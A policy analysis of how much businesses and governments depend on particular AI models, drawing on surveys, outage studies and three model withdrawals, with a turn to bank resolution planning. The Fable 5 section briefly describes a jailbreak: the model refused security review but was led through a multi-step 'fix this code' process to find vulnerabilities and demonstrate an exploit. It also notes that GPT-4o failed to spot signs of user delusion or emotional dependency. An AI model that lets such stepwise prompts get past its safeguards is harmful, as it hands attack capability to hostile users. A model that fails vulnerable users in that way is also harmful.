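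None of these surveys measures dependence. They count a bakery that writes its advertisements with ChatGPT the same as a vendor whose whole product is a model. They may also miss firms that don't know their accounting or claims software calls a model.

### Market shares and second suppliers

Dependence on one developer is less of a problem if businesses already use several. The available figures on this come from investors and private companies rather than statistical agencies.

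The payments company Ramp tracks which AI developers its customers pay, using card and bill payments from more than 70,000 American businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* The venture capital firm a16z asked 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue which models their companies use. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, has invested heavily in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2025). AIgazine reported Menlo's market-share figures for 2025, and SaaStr reported a survey of about 500 respondents by the firm Enterprise Technology Research. The Ramp shares below are for April 2026 and come from The Decoder.

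| Who collected the figures | What they measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z, late 2025 | Large companies using the developer's models in live products or work | 78% | 44% | – |
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Share of business use | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Enterprise Technology Research, March 2026 | Companies using the models and planning to continue | 56% | 48% | 40% |
| Ramp, April 2026 | Businesses paying the developer | 32.3% | 34.4% | – |

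The surveys from OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors each show the company that the investor backs in the lead. They measured different things, so bias may not be the reason, but neither ranking deserves much trust. Ramp has no obvious favourite, but its customers are unusual. It describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", roughly five times the Census Bureau's estimate. In all of these figures, a few developers serve most of the market, so revoking either OpenAI's or Anthropic's licence would affect a large part of it.

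Many businesses pay more than one developer. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*, a post from the time of Ramp's Winter 2026 spending report, found that 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The Enterprise Technology Research shares add up to 144 percent, so at least 22 percent of respondents used two or more of the three developers, and probably many more did. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives the highest figure, citing the a16z survey, in which 81 percent of executives used at least three families of models. But that figure covers models "in testing or production", so it includes companies that serve their customers with one model and are only testing two others.

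A company that pays two developers may still lack a substitute for either one's model. One of Kharazian's explanations for the overlap is that engineers prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If the engineers lost theirs, the company would already have an account with a rival, but nobody would have tested the engineers' work on the rival's model. Kharazian's other explanation is that companies are trying Anthropic as a second supplier and will eventually settle on one, in which case the overlap will shrink.

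Use can be more concentrated in one kind of work than in the market as a whole. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched public software projects for the marks that AI coding agents leave on their changes. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code made half of the roughly 1.77 million changes that the search could attribute to an agent. The count omits agents that leave no mark, so Claude Code's true share could be smaller.

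### Programmers who lost one model

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 let researchers test dependence on a single model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, but never Fable 5. Hua measured how often projects accepted a programmer's proposed code changes within seven days, then subtracted the change in this rate among Opus 4.8 users from the change among Fable 5 users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes effects shared by both groups.

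The programmers switched models almost at once. Fable 5 appeared on 82.3 percent of their proposed changes before the suspension and 0.9 percent during it, when Opus 4.8 appeared on 74.6 percent. The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The programmers also kept proposing changes at a similar rate, averaging 4.8 a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Once access returned, Fable 5 appeared on only 26.9 percent of their changes.

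These people took about a day to switch, and the loss was too small to detect. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the suspension began, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it. The replacement also came from the same developer and worked in the same tool. Worse code could have gone unnoticed, because the study measured whether projects accepted these programmers' changes. Projects accepted more than 90 percent of them even before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved their own work in 95 percent of the accepted changes. The study is good evidence that losing a new model does little harm to programmers' work when a close substitute remains, but a product that has run on one model for a year could be much harder to move.

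### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In an older, longer case, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the ban ended in late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that, on the first two business days, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation released finished software less often. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. People often quote this result as a 50 percent fall in Italian programmers' output, but broader measures of these users' activity did not change significantly.

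A year later, the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared Italian users of the code-hosting site GitHub with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in all, over four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant overall effect on output, except that Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners had trouble spotting them.

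A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent, and it fell most among less experienced programmers.

The disagreement about novices may come from the different periods, comparison countries or measures of output. The longer study is more useful for judging a revocation, because programming projects run for weeks and a four-day window can easily miss a delay. Both studies probably understate the effect on people who relied on ChatGPT, since neither could identify them and their averages include people who had never used it. Italians could also get around the ban with a virtual private network, and the ban left OpenAI's other services in place. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant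 that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working.

Financial effects looked larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, studied Italian companies' share prices during the ban. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed similar European ones by about 8.7 percent. Four weeks of lost output is far too little to explain that gap, so investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation to follow. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) offers more direct evidence of disrupted work. It found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

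### Outages lasting hours

An outage cuts off users in every country, so a virtual private network doesn't help. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on the service. Singapore Management University, where two of them work, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 percent relative to average volume during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* measured small investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that volume was 5.6 percent lower while ChatGPT was down.

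Such numbers show that many investors were using ChatGPT, but they don't show that the outages did much damage. An investor who waits two hours to buy a share usually loses little, and some may have been better off not trading.

An outage can also affect a developer's whole range of models. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic reported elevated errors on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models at once. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists the duration as 1 hour 18 minutes. A business that kept one Claude model as the backup for another could have lost both. Such an incident quickly shows which businesses can switch automatically to another developer, but almost any business can survive 78 minutes by waiting.

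The evidence on losing all models comes from a very small experiment. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without any language model and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment due that week. Some also found colleagues more helpful than the models. A study of ten volunteers who knew it would end on the fourth day doesn't show how a company would cope, but the participants postponed work, which matters for interpreting every short study.

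### From days to months

Multiplying a day's loss by the length of a revocation could overestimate or underestimate the total. Losses shrink as people adopt a substitute, as the programmers in Hua's study did within a day, but they may grow if no substitute exists. A team that postpones a fifth of its work is less than a day behind after four days. After three months it is more than two and a half weeks behind, and its customers may have gone elsewhere. The evidence from Italy is consistent with this, since the loss appeared in the four-week study but mostly did not in the four-day one.

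The studies also observe only people, a limitation that more time would not fix. People can open another chatbot, search the web or work the problem out themselves, but a product that calls a model automatically has no such options unless a programmer has built them in. None of these studies measured how many days a downstream business took to restore its product or how much money it lost each day, the two quantities a regulator most needs to estimate the cost of revocation.

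Dependence on AI in general may be increasing as people delegate more. Hua cites a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, published in December 2025, in which more than half said they could fully hand off at most a fifth of their work. That may have changed in the year since. People who still supervise most of what a model does can take the work over again, at least slowly. But a junior developer in Oh and colleagues' study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" after relying on a model for too long. Companies that replace staff with agents could lose the ability to do the work themselves entirely.

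### Inconvenience and critical functions

Most of the losses so far are inconveniences or ordinary business costs. A critical function, by contrast, is a service whose sudden loss would seriously harm people or firms outside the contract. In November 2026 a communications failure grounded aircraft in the United States for hours, and other faults delayed banking and disrupted email around the world. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up*, attribute the week's problems to routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The episode shows how far the harm can spread when a critical function fails. Nobody had withdrawn an AI model, however, so it is not evidence that any critical function yet depends on a particular model.

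A use of AI comes close to being critical when the work can't wait and people can't take it over at the necessary volume. Programming mostly doesn't meet that test because it can wait, and the shops' customer-service assistant doesn't meet it either. But if a bank used the same assistant to block stolen cards at night, an outage could cost its customers money within minutes. Whether a use is critical therefore depends on the business using the AI, and a developer several companies away may not know.

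Dependence is probably greatest in cyber defence. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe how AI tools have found weaknesses that companies are racing to patch before hackers can use them. If a government withdrew a model because it was too good at hacking, defenders might lose it partway through this work while attackers carried on with other tools. The people harmed would include customers of companies that had never used the model.

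Finance may be another sector that depends heavily on AI models. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors the global financial system, examined banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers and identified vulnerabilities in how critical the services are, how concentrated supply is and how easily suppliers can be replaced. In an August 2026 letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for preparation for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Bailey was writing mainly about cyberattacks, but a revocation could also disrupt many firms at once. A bank can wait to replace a model that drafts its research notes, but it could not hold up payments for a month because it had lost the model that screens them.

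The number of banks that use hosted models for work of that kind is unknown. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that the Board found dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce and companies disclose little. For each critical service, a regulator would need to know which models the service calls, including those inside purchased software, and how long it can be down before outsiders suffer. The regulator would also need to know how long switching took in an actual drill and how many staff could realistically do the work by hand. Without these facts, it has to rely on estimates from the affected companies, which have a strong incentive to exaggerate their dependence if they want to keep the model.

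## Three withdrawals of models already in use

Actual withdrawals can be used to check such estimates. The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the Pentagon spent much of the same year removing Claude from its systems, and OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025. In each case people were already using the model, and their dependence could have prevented the withdrawal, delayed it, changed its terms or made no difference.

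### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the more restricted version, went on general sale, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that ended access to both models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which the government uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any foreign national use either model, including people living in the United States and its own employees. Whether export law reaches this far is unsettled.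 An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

Customers had almost no warning. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The calls began to fail at 9:59 pm, less than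 five hours after the letter arrived. This log is better evidence of how long access lasted than the shorter figure in Indusface's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, which refers to the time Anthropic had to comply.

The administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models by phrasing requests to get past the safeguards. Its immediate reason was a report from Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The method sounds mundane, since according to Forrester's *Total Recall*, which relies on the security researcher Katie Moussouris, Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but could be led through a manual, multi-step process to "fix this code".

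Anthropic objected to the evidence, the standard and the procedure. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, and it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

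If those tests are accurate, the suspension prevented very little of the harm described in the Amazon report, because an attacker could have used Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic was recommending to customers as a replacement. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and they don't fully resolve the government's worry. Somebody who gets past a safeguard once may do it again, and next time might reach the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.

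Anthropic replied that Fable 5's filters deliberately blocked a wide margin of harmless requests as a precaution, and that the reported technique got only requests within that margin past the filters. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds this reply awkward from a company that had advertised how dangerous such models could be. The two positions are compatible, since a jailbreak of a dangerous model may let through only harmless requests. A regulator would still have struggled to tell within a few days whether that was true of this one.

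#### What depended on Fable 5

The clearest documented effect on a downstream product was on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which lost Fable 5 on the day of the order (GitHub, 2026). Copilot's other Claude models kept working. Business customers had access to Fable 5 only if an administrator had switched it on, which must have limited how many of them had come to use it in three days.

Forrester thought large companies were unlikely to be substantially affected, because most had tested the model but had not yet built it into products. The research firm Gartner reached the same view in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Indian executives described a worse effect. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, called it "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction". But none of the executives Indusface quotes named a product that had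 failed or put a figure on the loss.

*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) gives some idea of the scale, using traffic data from OpenRouter, a gateway (software that can redirect an application's calls from one model to another). Anthropic's share of the text that customers sent through OpenRouter fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of the suspension. The analysis attributes most of the loss to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that appeared on 16 June and reached a 6.7 percent share by the end of the month.

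That conclusion is shaky. GLM-5.2 was new and sold for about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have won customers even without the suspension. Anthropic's traffic in that last week was 5.63 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Many customers therefore seem to have stayed with Anthropic's other models, as the programmers in Hua's study did.

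Even after its return, Fable 5 was a small part of Anthropic's business. The investor Tunguz, citing Ramp's data, says it accounted for 6 percent of Anthropic tokens and 11 percent of spending on Anthropic a month after launch.

A replacement was available, but not everyone was switched to it automatically. Willison's script received an error message that advised using Opus 4.8, which helps a person but not a product whose code names only Fable 5. Gartner told companies to choose a substitute for each task themselves, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour.

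#### How the suspension ended

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The arrangement resembles the approved-customer list that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, and it let some defenders use the model again while foreign customers were still waiting. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. It returned to Copilot the same day, according to a GitHub post reproduced by TraeAI (2026).

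As concessions, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interferes with more harmless coding requests than before, so customers who used Fable 5 for routine debugging got back a slightly worse product.

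Dependence did not prevent this withdrawal or delay it by even a day. This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that a model with very many users cannot be withdrawn. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But three days of wide availability do not show that those people depended on it, and Forrester warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life.

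It is also doubtful that the Commerce Department weighed the disruption at all. Its letter covered only foreign nationals, so officials may not have expected American customers to lose access too. The public explanations for lifting the controls don't mention businesses' losses either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong hands. Because the department didn't visibly weigh disruption against danger, the case can't show what a regulator that did so would decide.

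### Claude at the Pentagon

The US military had much longer to become dependent. Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified systems in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude, accessed through the defence software company Palantir, was still the only model available on those systems in February 2026.

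The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). That designation could also force military contractors to drop Claude. Anthropic sued, and a judge in California ruled in its favour, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

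#### A deadline that moved

Werner's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use* (2026) notes that most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's models at once, but the Pentagon got six months. This difference is the best evidence in the three cases that dependence changed the terms of a withdrawal. Before the order, a senior official had told Axios that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" if the government dropped Anthropic (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

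Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued a memo on 6 March to carry out the order. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from important systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors had the same time to stop using them on Pentagon work, according to CBS News. The memo also allowed exceptions beyond the deadline for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026).

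A second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), moved the deadline to 29 September by restarting the 180 days. Six months from Hegseth's order would have ended on 27 August, and 180 days from Davies's memo would have ended on 2 September. The second memo was almost identical to the first, but it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The first memo had warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet officials left Claude in place for six months and allowed exceptions. They may have judged that removing it suddenly was riskier still, which is what a regulator would do if the argument about dependence is right. Or they may not have thought Claude very dangerous. According to Mishcon de Reya, the California judge found that the government's measures looked designed to punish Anthropic rather than to deal with a real security concern.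 A government that doubts the danger loses little by waiting, so the six months don't show how long it would tolerate a model it feared.

#### What the military had built on Claude

Staff used Claude to write software, search large collections of data and support operations, including those in the war with Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A source told Reuters, in an investigation carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. But Claude's role was limited, at least on the classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and could not fire a weapon.

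Estimates of the switching time varied widely because they covered different steps. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But each replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, expected that even starting to move operations in Iran off Claude would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

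Staff had to adjust too. People who had used Claude for months knew which answers to distrust. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A count of systems moved does not include this adjustment, which may last longer than the technical work.

Companies outside the classified networks could move much faster. Capital Brief reports that within days of the order, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it. They had a strong motive because their military contracts were at stake, and they probably had less software to rebuild.

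#### Staff who expected a reversal

Many Pentagon staff did not want to stop using Claude. Some told Reuters that it was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this", and some of them went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

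Some delayed because they expected the order to be temporary. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months ran out. Contractors wondered whether to switch completely or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

Delays like these could defeat the purpose of a notice period. A business that expects the regulator to back down has a reason not to spend money on preparing. If most businesses wait, they will be unprepared when the deadline arrives, and the regulator will be under pressure to extend it. Breaking Defense does not say why the Pentagon restarted its countdown in April, so there is no proof that slow compliance was the cause. Still, for a notice period to work, the government has to convince the people affected that the shutdown will happen.

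#### Seven months later

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago".

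Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports Michael's view that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Michael added that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster. This may be true, but Michael had good reason to present the change as a success, and no published test compares the replacements on the military's tasks.

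The Pentagon stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products in early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on the BBC's coverage. The report puts the delay at about two months and explains that Claude was built into several systems. But the BBC's report came out on 5 October, less than six weeks after the August deadline and less than a week after the September one.

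The whole process took a little over seven months, roughly half of Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon may have hurried the approvals, or Saunders may have been thinking of harder cases. The difference gives regulators some reason to doubt switching times estimated by the affected industry, but this is a single case and the Pentagon had an enormous budget. Unlike a hospital, it could also order its suppliers to work faster and rewrite its own approval rules.

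Dependence therefore delayed this withdrawal but did not prevent it. The Pentagon also lost every Anthropic model at once, so its experience resembles the revocation of a developer's licence more than the loss of a single model. But the Pentagon was a customer deciding for itself, so it could weigh the inconvenience against its reasons for leaving, set its own deadline and grant itself exceptions. A regulator would have to decide for thousands of businesses whose systems it had never seen, and some of them would gain nothing from the disruption.

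### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began withdrawing eight older models from ChatGPT. These included GPT-4o, which had been available for about fifteen months and was the default model for most users. OpenAI gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. As each account received GPT-5, it lost the old models, and existing conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI withdrew the older models partly to spare people a confusing menu of model names.

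OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, so downstream businesses whose software called the model saw no change. People who used it through ChatGPT lost it overnight. The removal therefore mainly affected consumers and people who used ChatGPT directly at work. In effect, OpenAI exempted the customers for whom an unannounced change would have been most expensive.

Users protested immediately. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o. About 13 percent expressed practical dependence, such as having built the model into their work, and about 27 percent expressed emotional attachment. One user called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". But 93 of the 192 posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, so only about 7 percent of all posts gave purely practical reasons.

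The study cannot show how much work stopped, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are not a representative sample of users. It does show that a model can be hard to replace even when its successor is better at most tasks. For example, a user who had chosen GPT-4o for its tone could not recover that tone by switching to a model that wrote better code.

OpenAI decided to restore GPT-4o within about a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Reddit that the model would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, which VentureBeat says included business and university accounts. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Some customers had been cancelling their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). Altman later admitted that OpenAI had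 "totally screwed up" parts of the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

This is the only one of the three cases in which a withdrawal was clearly reversed because users depended on the model. It was also the easiest withdrawal to reverse, since OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o as an emergency measure, and restoring it used some computing capacity and caused the company only slight embarrassment.

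Days before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The users most upset by its removal may have included some of those at greatest risk from keeping it. OpenAI did not give this safety concern as its reason for removing the model, so nobody can say that it knowingly traded safety for subscriptions. But the episode suggests that if a regulator had ordered the removal because of emotional dependence, the people it wanted to protect could have led the opposition.

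#### The second removal

OpenAI tried again six months later, and this time it did not reverse the decision. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that people who had asked for the model back needed more time to move some of their work and preferred its conversational style. The company had since given newer models more adjustable personalities, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

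That percentage understates the remaining dependence. Only paying users had been able to choose GPT-4o since its return, so its share among them must have been higher. In a service that already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, even a tenth of a percent could be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions before the deadline. The campaign also continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that its supporters debated notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready, and discussed their experiences with the model and their distrust of OpenAI.

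OpenAI gave business customers more time to adapt. They could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, according to *Farewell, GPT-4o*, a blog post by the software company Context Studios. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that large organisations and universities can now also turn some older models back on for a limited period while they adapt their work. GPT-4o also remained available through the API after its removal from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

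OpenAI gave only 15 days' formal notice, but most people had already moved to newer models in the six months since August, without a deadline. By February too few users remained to threaten OpenAI's revenue, though some of them may have been as attached as ever. The delay had made the withdrawal easier, which fits the case for notice in the cost model. Delay worked here because OpenAI was also improving the substitute and considered the risk of running GPT-4o for another half a year acceptable.

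### Who bears the cost of disruption

The newest model was withdrawn fastest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, while GPT-4o and the Pentagon's classified version of Claude had each been in use for about fifteen months. O'Brien and colleagues would predict this, since dependence takes time to build. But the cases differ in many other ways, so length of service may not be the main reason.

Another explanation is that OpenAI and the Pentagon would have suffered from their own decisions. OpenAI stood to lose subscribers, and the Pentagon would have lost a tool during a war. The Commerce Department lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. If this explanation is right, a regulator could be less hesitant than we would expect from the argument about dependence, because the outage harms other people. It might even be too willing to act, since the same administration gave its own military six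 months but gave Anthropic's customers a few hours.

A regulator still faces some pressure over the costs it imposes, because businesses can complain to ministers and legislators or sue. Withdrawing a model that has run payment systems for two years would bring far more complaints than withdrawing one released that week. Procedure affects how much these complaints matter. The Commerce Department's letter arrived without warning or interagency review, so the businesses that would lose access had no chance to object beforehand. The European Commission's structured dialogue leaves more time for lobbying and for checking whether the businesses' fears are justified.

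In all three cases, people also kept a partial alternative. Fable 5's customers still had Opus 4.8, the Pentagon could keep using Claude where no alternative would work, and businesses could still use GPT-4o through the API. No government has yet withdrawn a model against the wishes of many businesses that had relied on it for a year and had no close substitute from the same developer. Governments have more often had to close failing banks, and bank regulators have spent years working out how to do so without cutting off the customers who depend on them.

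## Bank resolution planning: separating the firm from the functions others need

In the autumn of 2008, a government with a large failing bank could let it go bankrupt or rescue it with public money. In a bankruptcy, accounts and trades would freeze while a court worked out who owed what to whom, and companies that had merely kept their money there might be unable to pay their staff. A rescue kept the accounts working but also spared the shareholders and lenders who had financed the bank's mistakes. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, lending between banks almost stopped, and governments mostly chose rescue. Switzerland, for example, bailed out UBS, which had lost heavily on American mortgages.

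Regulators have since developed a third option, resolution. The authorities take control of the failed bank, make its owners and lenders bear the losses, and keep running the services that other people need. In November 2011, the G20 governments endorsed an international standard for resolution, the Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes. The Financial Stability Board (2024), which wrote it, still treats its twelve attributes as the standard for any financial institution whose failure could damage the whole system. Under them, authorities can replace managers, transfer a bank's business and write off its debts without the consent of shareholders or creditors. The attributes also call for a resolution plan, which the authorities and the bank prepare in advance. Investment Executive traces these plans, or "living wills", to the bailouts of the financial crisis.

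An AI regulator with similar powers could close a developer while the most important downstream businesses kept operating. How realistic this is depends on what bank resolution plans involve and how well they have worked when banks failed.

### How a resolution plan works

Planning starts with a list of critical functions. Under the Financial Stability Board's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), a function is critical only if the bank provides it to outsiders and its sudden loss would probably do them serious harm, spread to other firms or undermine confidence in the market. Authorities apply three tests:

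1. Impact. They ask who relies on the function and how quickly a stoppage would hurt them.
2. Supply. They count the other providers and ask whether those providers would want the customers, and how long the move would take.
3. The particular bank. They ask whether its share of the market is large enough for its own failure to matter.

A bank's handling of wage payments for half a country's employers would meet all three, but its merger advice would not, however profitable, because clients can hire another adviser. The Single Resolution Board's *Guidance on the Critical Function Report* (2018), which applies in the European Union, therefore distinguishes critical functions from "core business lines", which matter because they earn the bank money.

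The supply test assesses substitutability based on whether providers use common standards and interfaces, how far they tailor the product to each customer, and whether rivals would be in trouble at the same time. According to the guidance, however, preparing for an unlikely failure may cost customers too much.

The planners then map the shared services, such as computer systems, that each critical function needs. If payments run on a system that belongs to the bank's trading subsidiary, closing that subsidiary would stop the payments too. A service that the bank could easily buy elsewhere, such as building maintenance, doesn't count as critical even if the bank can't work without it.

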